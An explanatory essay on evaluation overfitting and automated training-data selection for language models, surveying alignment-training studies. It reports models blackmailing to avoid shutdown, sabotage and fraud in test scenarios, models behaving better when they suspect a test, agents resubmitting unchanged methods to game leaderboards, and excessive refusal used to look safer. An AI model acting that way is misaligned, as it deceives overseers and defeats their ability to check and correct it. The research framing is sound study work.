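Developers usually look at one result, change the data and test again, so later candidates depend on earlier scores. An extreme example shows that total scores alone are enough to overfit a test. Someone who knows none of the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions fills in 100 answer sheets at random and learns only the total score of each. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will get about 64% on that test and 50% on any other. Changing a data mix gives a developer much less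 control over individual answers, so the outer loop should overfit more slowly, but it uses the same kind of information.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle's machine-learning competitions as real examples of overfitting to a reused test set. Entrants submit models repeatedly, and the organisers score them on a fixed, hidden test set. At the end, the organisers score each entrant's best models on a new set. Comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting to the first set.

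### Separate sets for diagnosis, selection and the final test

The standard remedy is to divide the questions into three sets before the first round:

- On the *diagnosis set*, the developer reads the student's individual errors and builds the weakness profile.
- On the *selection set*, the developer looks only at total scores, and uses them to choose between data mixes, rounds or training settings.
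- On the *held-out test*, the developer scores the chosen student once, at the end, and reports the result whatever it is.

A held-out test of 500 questions still has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, but the score is as likely to be too low as too high. If the developer changes the data in response to a disappointing score, the held-out test becomes a second selection set, and the next version of the student needs a new held-out test.

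New test questions are expensive, so researchers have found ways to reuse old ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method called the reusable holdout. A program compares each result on the analyst's working data with the same result on the held-out set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the program releases the held-out result with random noise added. The idea comes from *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. Here, it limits how much the analyst can learn about any one question.

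The held-out set still becomes unreliable with enough reuse. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false leads it can catch grows with the square of its size, so a set with twice as many questions can catch about four times as many. The paper proposes a stricter method that answers only yes or no. A developer could apply this idea by having a program report only whether a new data mix beats the current one by a fixed margin.

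Dividing the questions protects against luck, but not against a flaw that all three sets share. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on training models with human feedback distinguishes overfitting from *over-optimization*. An overfitted student does well on questions that guided its training and worse on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimized student does well on both, but the test only approximates what the developer wanted, and further training raises the score at the expense of that goal. If one judge model marks all three sets and gives longer answers higher marks, a student that learns to pad its answers will score higher on every set.

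### Behaving well only in situations like the test

*Alignment evaluations* test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by being honest. They are especially easy to mistake for the real goal. Solving new geometry problems shows that a student can do geometry. But a test of deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) has to establish when a student tells the truth, since almost any student already can, and no test covers every situation.

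In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen designed its cars to switch to a cleaner mode under laboratory conditions, and on the road they emitted as much as 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. A student model could acquire a similar switch by accident. If training rewards honesty only in scenes that look like the test, the student may stay dishonest elsewhere.

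Anthropic had a version of this problem with its Claude models. In its 2025 *Agentic misalignment* experiments, a model working for an invented company could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an employee, and models from several developers often did so. To fix this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, each tempting the model to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted the temptation. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

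| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that resist | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets look equally good on these tests alone. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misconduct on automated audits that Kutasov and colleagues had held out. The advice data did better on an older version of those audits, even though in that data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself can act. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on scenarios like the tests risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much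 rarer overall.

The quality of the answers mattered as much as the topic. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the fault and concluded that Claude 4's safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. A weakness profile built from the test results would instead have listed something like "blackmail scenarios". When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to those chats, scores on the misconduct tests improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Because they had diagnosed the cause, they could write data that looked nothing like the test, so the test remained useful for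 checking the result.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents run the whole outer loop and built in several defences against overfitting. They studied ten faults, each in a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

| Student | Faults |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Sycophancy; prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output); reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) |
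| Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks (answering a harmful request in disguise); privacy violations |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Power seeking; hallucination |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deception |
| Olmo-3-7B | Social bias; concealing uncertainty |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results. For each new method, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any scores, then trained the student for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agent could build data from templates, public collections and the student's own answers, but not from a stronger model or any benchmark. A monitoring model read the code first and rejected methods that broke these rules.

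A separate program then scored the student on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the questions. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. A student that goes from 40% to 70%, for example, has closed half of its gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.36, and one benchmark with no improvement makes the overall score zero.

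For all ten faults, the best overall score rose during the search. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap. It used pairs of prompts identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The student learned to correct the false statement and carry on from the true one. Training on false statements alone might have taught it to contradict whatever users wrote.

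Across all ten faults, 74% of the agents' 1,601 methods used the student's own answers as training data, and 63% included something to preserve its general abilities, such as replaying ordinary instructions. But better data alone did little to reduce sycophancy. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, they closed 4.5% of the gap with any data they liked and 6.0% with unaltered public data. When they could also train the student to stay close to the output of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, they closed 26.4%. Each version of the search ran only once, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the training method mattered more than the choice of data for this fault.

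Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

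The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers never saw a result and so couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. The agents' methods differed a lot in quality, so the inflation is probably smaller. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

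Some agents tried to benefit from the same kind of luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One of these reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none became a reported result.

### Checking the agents' methods on other tests

The scored benchmarks guided the search, so the evidence that the methods work has to come from elsewhere. Chen, Wen and Kirchner made three further checks:

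- They scored the leading method for each fault on a hidden benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. It beat the untrained student on all ten faults.
- They ran audits with Petri, a program in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the student while another grades the student's worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns.
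- They applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains on the hidden benchmarks and in the audits largely held up.

Scores on the hidden benchmark also determined which of the leading methods went on to the second and third checks, so the benchmark served as a selection set. Petri's audits were not used to choose the methods, so they are the cleaner final test.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the students had memorised questions or improved only on the scored benchmarks. Improvement limited to the scored benchmark did occur when Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second and −12% on a third. The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams, each scored on its own benchmark. Every team improved on its own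 benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. The agents had overfitted to a benchmark without seeing any of its questions. Scoring them on several benchmarks at once seems to have prevented this in the main study.

Even with several benchmarks, behaviour eventually stopped getting much safer as scores rose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri to check methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard for two faults. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

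| Fault | Untrained | Bottom method | Middle method | Top method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved nearly all of the improvement. The students may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or, being so small, they may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Four audited methods per fault, including one not in the table, are too few to tell.

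These checks have limits. By design, each hidden benchmark tests the same mechanism as the scored ones. The deception benchmarks, for instance, cover lying under pressure, so the student might still lie as much as before when instructed to. For some faults, the hidden benchmark was a different part of a scored one. For power seeking, for example, it used unseen games from the same collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the Petri audits, and it may miss the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

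The check on general abilities was also loose, because a method failed only if the student's score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Preventing that kind of damage becomes harder when agents optimise for the audit itself. In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in GLM-4-32B, and Petri scored the results. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but the program rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. Refusing more requests was an easy way to look safer, and excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

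Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 produced more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had around 2,400 examples, gave an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The Petri audit both guided this search and produced the final score, so the result lacks the independent test that makes the main study convincing.

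The faults discussed so far are ones a benchmark can already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research whose quality is hard to judge. Agents doing such research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a model that was still misaligned, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

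### What developers say about their own tests

Developers publish *system cards* with their models to describe their testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment. According to later cards, Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in its misconduct tests but later stopped.

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 attempts at the blackmail test and related tests. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than its predecessors to suspect a test, and it voiced similar suspicions in some of its training environments. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in realistic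 settings harder to predict. In the original experiments, Claude had also misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real.

Test awareness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the model also did better in situations that could easily occur in ordinary use, where it could not recognise a test. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic never trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

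For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also removed parts of the training that it suspected made the model more aware of tests. An early version mentioned testing less often, but the rate rose during training and ended up about the same as Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind users' requests also led it to consider testing as a motive.

To measure how much this awareness affected behaviour, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Misconduct rose only slightly in a few settings, including the blackmail test. Anthropic nevertheless stopped using the blackmail test and similar tests as its main evidence on this kind of misconduct because the model recognised them so often, even though they had been kept out of training.

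Evaluations still guide later training at Anthropic. The Sonnet 4.5 card says that Anthropic measures sycophancy in order to keep addressing it. Tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 found problems, including some in child safety. Anthropic dealt with most of them through the instructions its chat application gives the model, and said in the June 2026 system card that it was working to address them in training future models.

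Tests that resemble ordinary use are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes taking recent conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write its own final reply. Software then labels any replies that break the rules. OpenAI cautions that users' requests change over time and that it can't fully reconstruct the original settings.

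New scenarios can also reveal faults that the old ones miss. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new scenarios, in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that parts of the card are more reassuring than the evidence allows, partly because of test awareness and partly because the judges were models very similar to the one they assessed.

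### Whether to train on alignment tests or reserve them

The argument for using these tests in training is that they reveal real faults, which will remain in the released model if the developer ignores the results. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that training and evaluation can't be completely separated, because ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with good behaviour. The developer can only decide which measures to train on and which to hold back.

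The case for reserving alignment evaluations for testing is that training against them can teach the model to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is fairly open to training on such measures but calls this side effect very dangerous. It also argues that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it was not used in training.

As a middle course, the developer can use the test only to accept or reject finished models. Suppose one training recipe in ten produces an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. The developer tries recipes at random until a model passes. Out of 100 recipes, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the same figure in its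 own example. If the developer instead trains each model against the test until it passes, every misaligned model may pass too, in which case the chance falls back to 10%.

The outer loop lies between these two extremes. A developer who reads the failed transcripts and adjusts the data is not trying recipes at random, so later models are more likely to pass for the wrong reasons. If half of the misaligned models learn to pass, a model that passes has only a 17% chance of being aligned. The damage depends on how the developer uses the transcripts. Writing more scenarios like the failed ones is close to training on the test, but finding a gap in the safety training and filling it with different material puts much less information about the test into the training data.

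A reserved test is of little use if the developer ignores a failure on it, but the test loses some of its value once the developer responds to that failure. A developer therefore needs several dissimilar reserved tests. When a model fails one, the developer can move that test into the diagnosis set, study the failures, and judge the fix by the remaining tests.

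## Who chooses the data: researchers, a separate agent or the model being trained

A developer who studies a failed test and writes new data in response makes several decisions along the way, and software can take over any one of them without the others. Four of them determine who controls the training:

- the goal, meaning what the student should get better at and which test measures it
- the diagnosis of what the student is weak at
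- the choice or writing of the examples
- the approval of a training run on those examples.

In *self-directed data selection*, the model being trained chooses its own training data. An outer loop that runs without people is not necessarily self-directed, because a separate program or model can make all the decisions. In DataEnvGym, for example, GPT-4o chose the data for much smaller students, and in the Automated Researchers study Claude agents did so for small open models.

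A separate model that chooses the data stays the same while the student changes. If the student chooses its own data, each round of training also changes the model that makes the next choice, and a fault in the student can affect the data meant to correct it.

### A fixed rule that reads the student's loss

A student's performance can affect its training data even when the student doesn't choose any of it. In dynamic batch loading, a method used to train the Sheared LLaMA models, researchers chose the kinds of text, the target losses and the formula that adjusts the mix based on the student's losses. The student only predicts text and doesn't name kinds of text or request examples.

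The same is true of selecting high-loss seeds or discarding problems that the student always solves. A student could manipulate such a rule only by doing badly on purpose, which would require it to detect the measurement and predict how the rule responds to it.

### AutoTrainess: an agent with written instructions

An agent can choose the data using its own judgement instead of a formula. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small base model on one of seven tests. The main agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the students had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

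Agents with only a command line often made basic engineering mistakes, such as formatting the examples for the wrong chat template. The researchers therefore wrote down how experienced engineers work, as instructions and scripts. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The agent reviews earlier results, picks one main problem and states what would count as success.
2. It finds, cleans or writes examples aimed at that problem. It then checks them and either approves them, rebuilds them or looks for another source.
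3. It trains the student with a fixed software package.
4. It runs the real benchmark, reads 15 random answers, and attributes each main kind of failure to the data, the training or the prompt format.
5. It records the iteration in a log.

In a run on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the agent first improved the student with general medical chats. It then used the student's failures to write examples for the remaining weaknesses, such as travel summaries and safety in several languages, and the score again rose substantially. An agent without the evaluation instructions mostly kept its data fixed and retried training settings such as random seeds.

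The base models averaged 7.53 on PostTrainBench, which gives more weight to tests where instruction tuning helps less. The agent with only a command line raised the average to 23.21, and AutoTrainess raised it to 26.94. The instruction-tuned versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.14, so AutoTrainess closed about 45% of the gap between the base models and those versions. AutoTrainess's instructions helped a weaker agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more, raising its score from 12.13 to 19.58. But with GPT-5.4 and the Gemma student, AutoTrainess scored a point lower than the command line alone.

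Yu and colleagues also removed one group of instructions at a time, using Qwen3-4B as the student. The score fell from 32.6 to 29.1 without the instructions on data, 24.1 without those on logging and planning, 24.0 without those on evaluation and 20.2 without those on training. The last three scores are lower than the 26.7 the agent reached with no instructions. Either the groups of instructions work only in combination or scores vary a good deal between runs, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

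The agent diagnoses the student, builds the data and starts each training run. People set the goal and a list of hard limits:

- The agent may use outside models only to score answers, never to build data.
- It may not train on benchmark questions or on data that might overlap with them.
- It must start from the assigned base model and use only the assigned processors.
- It may not adjust the student's text-generation settings to raise the score.
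- It may not declare the task complete unless it reaches a target that people have set.

The ban on benchmark questions matters because the agent reads some of them along with their correct answers. The same benchmark is used for diagnosis, selection and the final score, so the gains may partly come from overfitting to it. The command-line agent also tested its students repeatedly, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either score alone.

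### AutoMaster: an agent that coaches the teacher

*AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a narrower job and used a better control. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, and the students were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks involved using a command line, searching the web and building software.

A teacher can solve a task and still show the student bad habits. AutoMaster's agent reads attempts by both, writes instructions to improve the teacher's attempts, and tries them on a few tasks. In one example, the teacher repaired a program that sometimes froze, but tested the repair only with the default four parallel workers. When the agent told it to check more thoroughly, it also tested one, two and eight workers. After trying out its instructions, the agent collects a larger batch of the teacher's attempts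 and selects 512 for training. This process runs for up to five rounds. The student restarts from its original weights each time, and the agent uses the test scores and transcripts to plan the next round.

The control trained on 512 randomly chosen successful attempts that the same teacher made without the agent's instructions. Both methods drew on the same 1,000 tasks and used the same training settings, so the control is close to a static baseline. Scores are percentages.

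| Test | Student | Original | Control | AutoMaster | Gain over control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4B | 15.73 | 22.47 | 28.09 | 5.62 (1.12 to 10.49) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9B | 25.47 | 26.59 | 35.58 | 8.99 (2.25 to 16.10) |
| BrowseComp | 4B | 33.69 | 43.24 | 46.13 | 2.88 (−1.08 to 6.85) |
| BrowseComp | 9B | 35.50 | 46.85 | 51.53 | 4.68 (0.72 to 8.83) |
| Doc2Repo | 4B | 21.39 | 32.30 | 33.72 | 1.42 (−1.94 to 5.33) |
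| Doc2Repo | 9B | 33.42 | 36.05 | 40.79 | 4.74 (0.65 to 8.93) |

Two of the six intervals include zero. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs or for the upward bias from choosing the best of five rounds, which arises because the benchmarks that guided the agent also supplied the final scores. For the smaller student on Terminal-Bench, the standard error from rerunning the test is about 1.3 points. If all five rounds had produced equally good students, this noise alone would make the best score about 1.5 points too high on average.

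The larger student beat the control in every round on all three tests, so selection can't explain all the gains. The smaller student beat it in every round only on Terminal-Bench. Removing either the written instructions or the agent's selection of attempts lowered the average score in all six settings, so both contributed.

Chen, Sun and colleagues chose the tests, the teacher, the pool of tasks, the number of examples, the training settings and the limit of five rounds. Within those limits the agent decided what to change and when to train, and the students made none of these choices.

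### On-Policy Self-Training: questions from a topic name

In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its own training questions. The students were two small versions of Google's Gemma 4, and each round had four steps:

1. The model receives a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question with reasoning and an answer.
2. It answers the question again without seeing its first answer, then answers a paraphrase. A program keeps the question only if all three answers agree.
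3. The student attempts the question several times, and the program drops it if every attempt gives the expected answer.
4. The student answers the remaining questions, while a copy of the model that can see the reasoning and answer rates each possible next word. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the copy's.

The copy's weights are a running average of the student's. Either this copy or the frozen original writes the questions, so the data come from versions of the model itself, with no stronger teacher.

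The smaller Gemma model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, rose from 37.5% to 47.7% when it answered without reasoning first, but only from 69.9% to 71.1% when it reasoned first. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from making the model's existing knowledge easier to use. Its score on GSM8K rose from 72.7% to 80.9% with reasoning. Training on topics from three tests at once lowered the score on MATH-500, which none of the topics targeted, from 56.5% to 51.6%.

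The researchers set the goal by choosing topics to match the tests, using the tests' own subject categories where these existed. They also wrote the filters for questions that were too easy or too unreliable. The model wrote the questions and answers.

### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to write programming problems and to solve them. For example, the model might write a program that reverses a list and choose 1, 2, 3 as the input. Python runs the program to get the correct output, and the model then has to predict that output without running any code. In a second type of problem, the model sees the program and output and has to find an input that produces that output. In a third, it sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that matches them.

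The model earns a reward for each problem it writes. If it always or never solves the problem, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved half the time earns 0.5. This is the error rule with impossible problems removed. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) instead tried a reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

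The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model averaged 50.4% on coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had trained only on programming problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used ordinary problems.

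People had already decided what kinds of problem the model could write, how to reward it and which software packages its programs could not use. The model wrote all of its own problems within those rules, so it had more control over its data than the students in the outer loops did.

### SEAL: data rewarded for their effect on the model

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model called SEAL to write useful training text for itself. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and writes statements that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the statements, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. For each passage, the program compares several sets of statements, keeps the set that raises the copy's score most, and trains the model to write more statements like those in that set.

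The table gives accuracy on the questions, in per cent, after two rounds of this training with 50 passages each.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passages only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and statements by the original Qwen | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passages and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passages and statements by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

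A small model can therefore learn to write training text that is about as useful to it as text from a much stronger model. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 with single passages is too small to matter, and its lead with 200 passages was measured on one set of 974 questions.

In a second experiment, a Llama model with one billion parameters chose training settings and ways to transform visual puzzles from a menu. After learning to choose, it solved new puzzles in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. The test used eight puzzles that the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. When people chose the settings, it solved all eight.

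SEAL is also slow, because each set of statements requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A batch of 50 passages with five sets each would take two to three hours if the checks ran one at a time. When the model kept training on new passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

### Whether any of these models chooses what it will become

The table shows who makes each of the four decisions. In the last three rows, the student or a copy of it writes the examples, but people or a fixed program still make the other decisions.

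| System | Goal | Diagnosis | Examples | Approval of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic batch loading | Researchers | Formula comparing losses | The same formula, from existing text | Researchers, once |
| AutoTrainess | Researchers | Separate agent | Separate agent | Separate agent, within ten hours |
| AutoMaster | Researchers | Separate agent | Separate agent and teacher | Separate agent, up to five rounds |
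| On-Policy Self-Training | Researchers, through topics | Fixed filters | Copy of the student | Fixed program |
| Absolute Zero | Researchers, through problem types and rewards | Fixed rule using the pass rate | Student | Fixed program |
| SEAL | Researchers, through passages and questions | Researchers' questions | Student | Fixed program |

None of these models has been shown to prefer one future version of itself to another and choose training data to produce that version. Absolute Zero's stated aim is for the model to propose tasks that maximise its learning progress, but the reward measures only how often the model currently fails.

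SEAL comes closest, because it rewards training text for its effect on the model that learns from it. But it measures that effect only by the model's score on questions the researchers supply, and the model doesn't see those questions when it writes its statements from the passage. Training can favour useful statements even if the model cannot identify what makes them useful.

Zweiger and colleagues propose two extensions that would give the model more control. In one, the model would write its own test questions, which would let it set part of the training goal. In the other, it would decide when to update its weights and so approve its own updates.

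### How much research the laboratories' models carry out

Developers' figures on automated research do not measure whether models choose their own training data. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports an estimate that Anthropic published in September. The 26% figure is for August, up from below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). On Anthropic's scale, the level below full autonomy means that the AI completes most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the measured tasks.

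Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records. Claude investigated how staff and models had carried them out, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. Any tendency of Claude to overrate or underrate its own contribution could therefore bias the ratings.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* gives the figure as 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher-workday, which sounds more like a measure of effort than of results.

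These figures cover research in general, including writing code and running experiments, and don't separate out the choice of training data. OpenAI also says it has an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Business Report, people still oversee research priorities, the evaluation of results, and decisions to scale up or pause.

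An agent that built all the data for the next model would still be running an outer loop, because it would be training a different model. That separation is less reassuring when one developer makes both models. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the two may share some faults even though their weights differ.

### Blind spots and inherited faults

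A model can't write a question about something it has never learned about. If it also writes and checks the answer, an error in what it learned can pass every step. Sick and colleagues acknowledge this for On-Policy Self-Training, whose checks measure whether the model's outputs agree with each other, not whether they are correct.

Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time. When it checks its own work, it runs on a setting that favours its most likely answer, so the wrong answer will probably pass. If the model then attempts the question eight times, there is an 83% chance that at least one attempt differs from the wrong answer. The program would keep the question for training, which could make the mistake more consistent. If the model gives the wrong answer every time, the program drops the question as already mastered, and the mistake remains.

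Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones. The MMLU score fell only from 42.7% to 40.8%, still above the original model's 37.5%, while the score for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. This result is only partly reassuring, because the copy that guides the student could often use its own knowledge to override the planted errors, but it is much less likely to override mistakes it makes itself.

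Some evidence also suggests that self-written problems don't extend a model's abilities very far. Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's trained models with the original models. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training seems to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the models to solve more problems. The models' output also became less varied during training.

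*Outside verifiers* are the most common remedy. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the correct output, so the model can't teach itself a wrong one. But while training Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao, Wu and colleagues occasionally saw chains of reasoning they found concerning, which they called the "uh-oh moment". Because Python checks only the answer, the reward couldn't discourage such reasoning when the answer was right.

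A separate agent that reads whole attempts can find faults that a check of the answer misses. In one AutoMaster task, the teacher's program met the required accuracy, but the teacher claimed higher precision than an independent check found. The agent wrote an instruction to test such claims, and the teacher then changed its method and confirmed the higher precision. The agent can find such faults only if it does not share them.

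*Logged data* let people trace a fault to the examples that caused it. AutoMaster links each student to its training set, the instructions given to the teacher and the test transcripts. AutoTrainess keeps a similar record. Removing its logging and planning instructions raised the failure rate of evaluation commands from 7.6% to 19.6%. This shows that the log helps the agent, but not how often a person reading it would find a harmful example.

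*Human approval* only works for as many examples as people can read. At five minutes per example, reviewing the 512 examples in one AutoMaster round would take about 43 hours. A reviewer who instead reads 50 chosen at random has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one faulty example if 5% of the 512 are faulty, and about a 40% chance if 1% are.

Laboratories already face this limit in related work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a person. Another program blocks about one agent action in 47,000. These numbers show how much people delegate to software, but they don't measure how many faults the software misses.

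A reviewer also can't find a topic the model never writes about just by reading examples. To find such a gap, the reviewer would have to compare the data with an independent list of what the student should learn.
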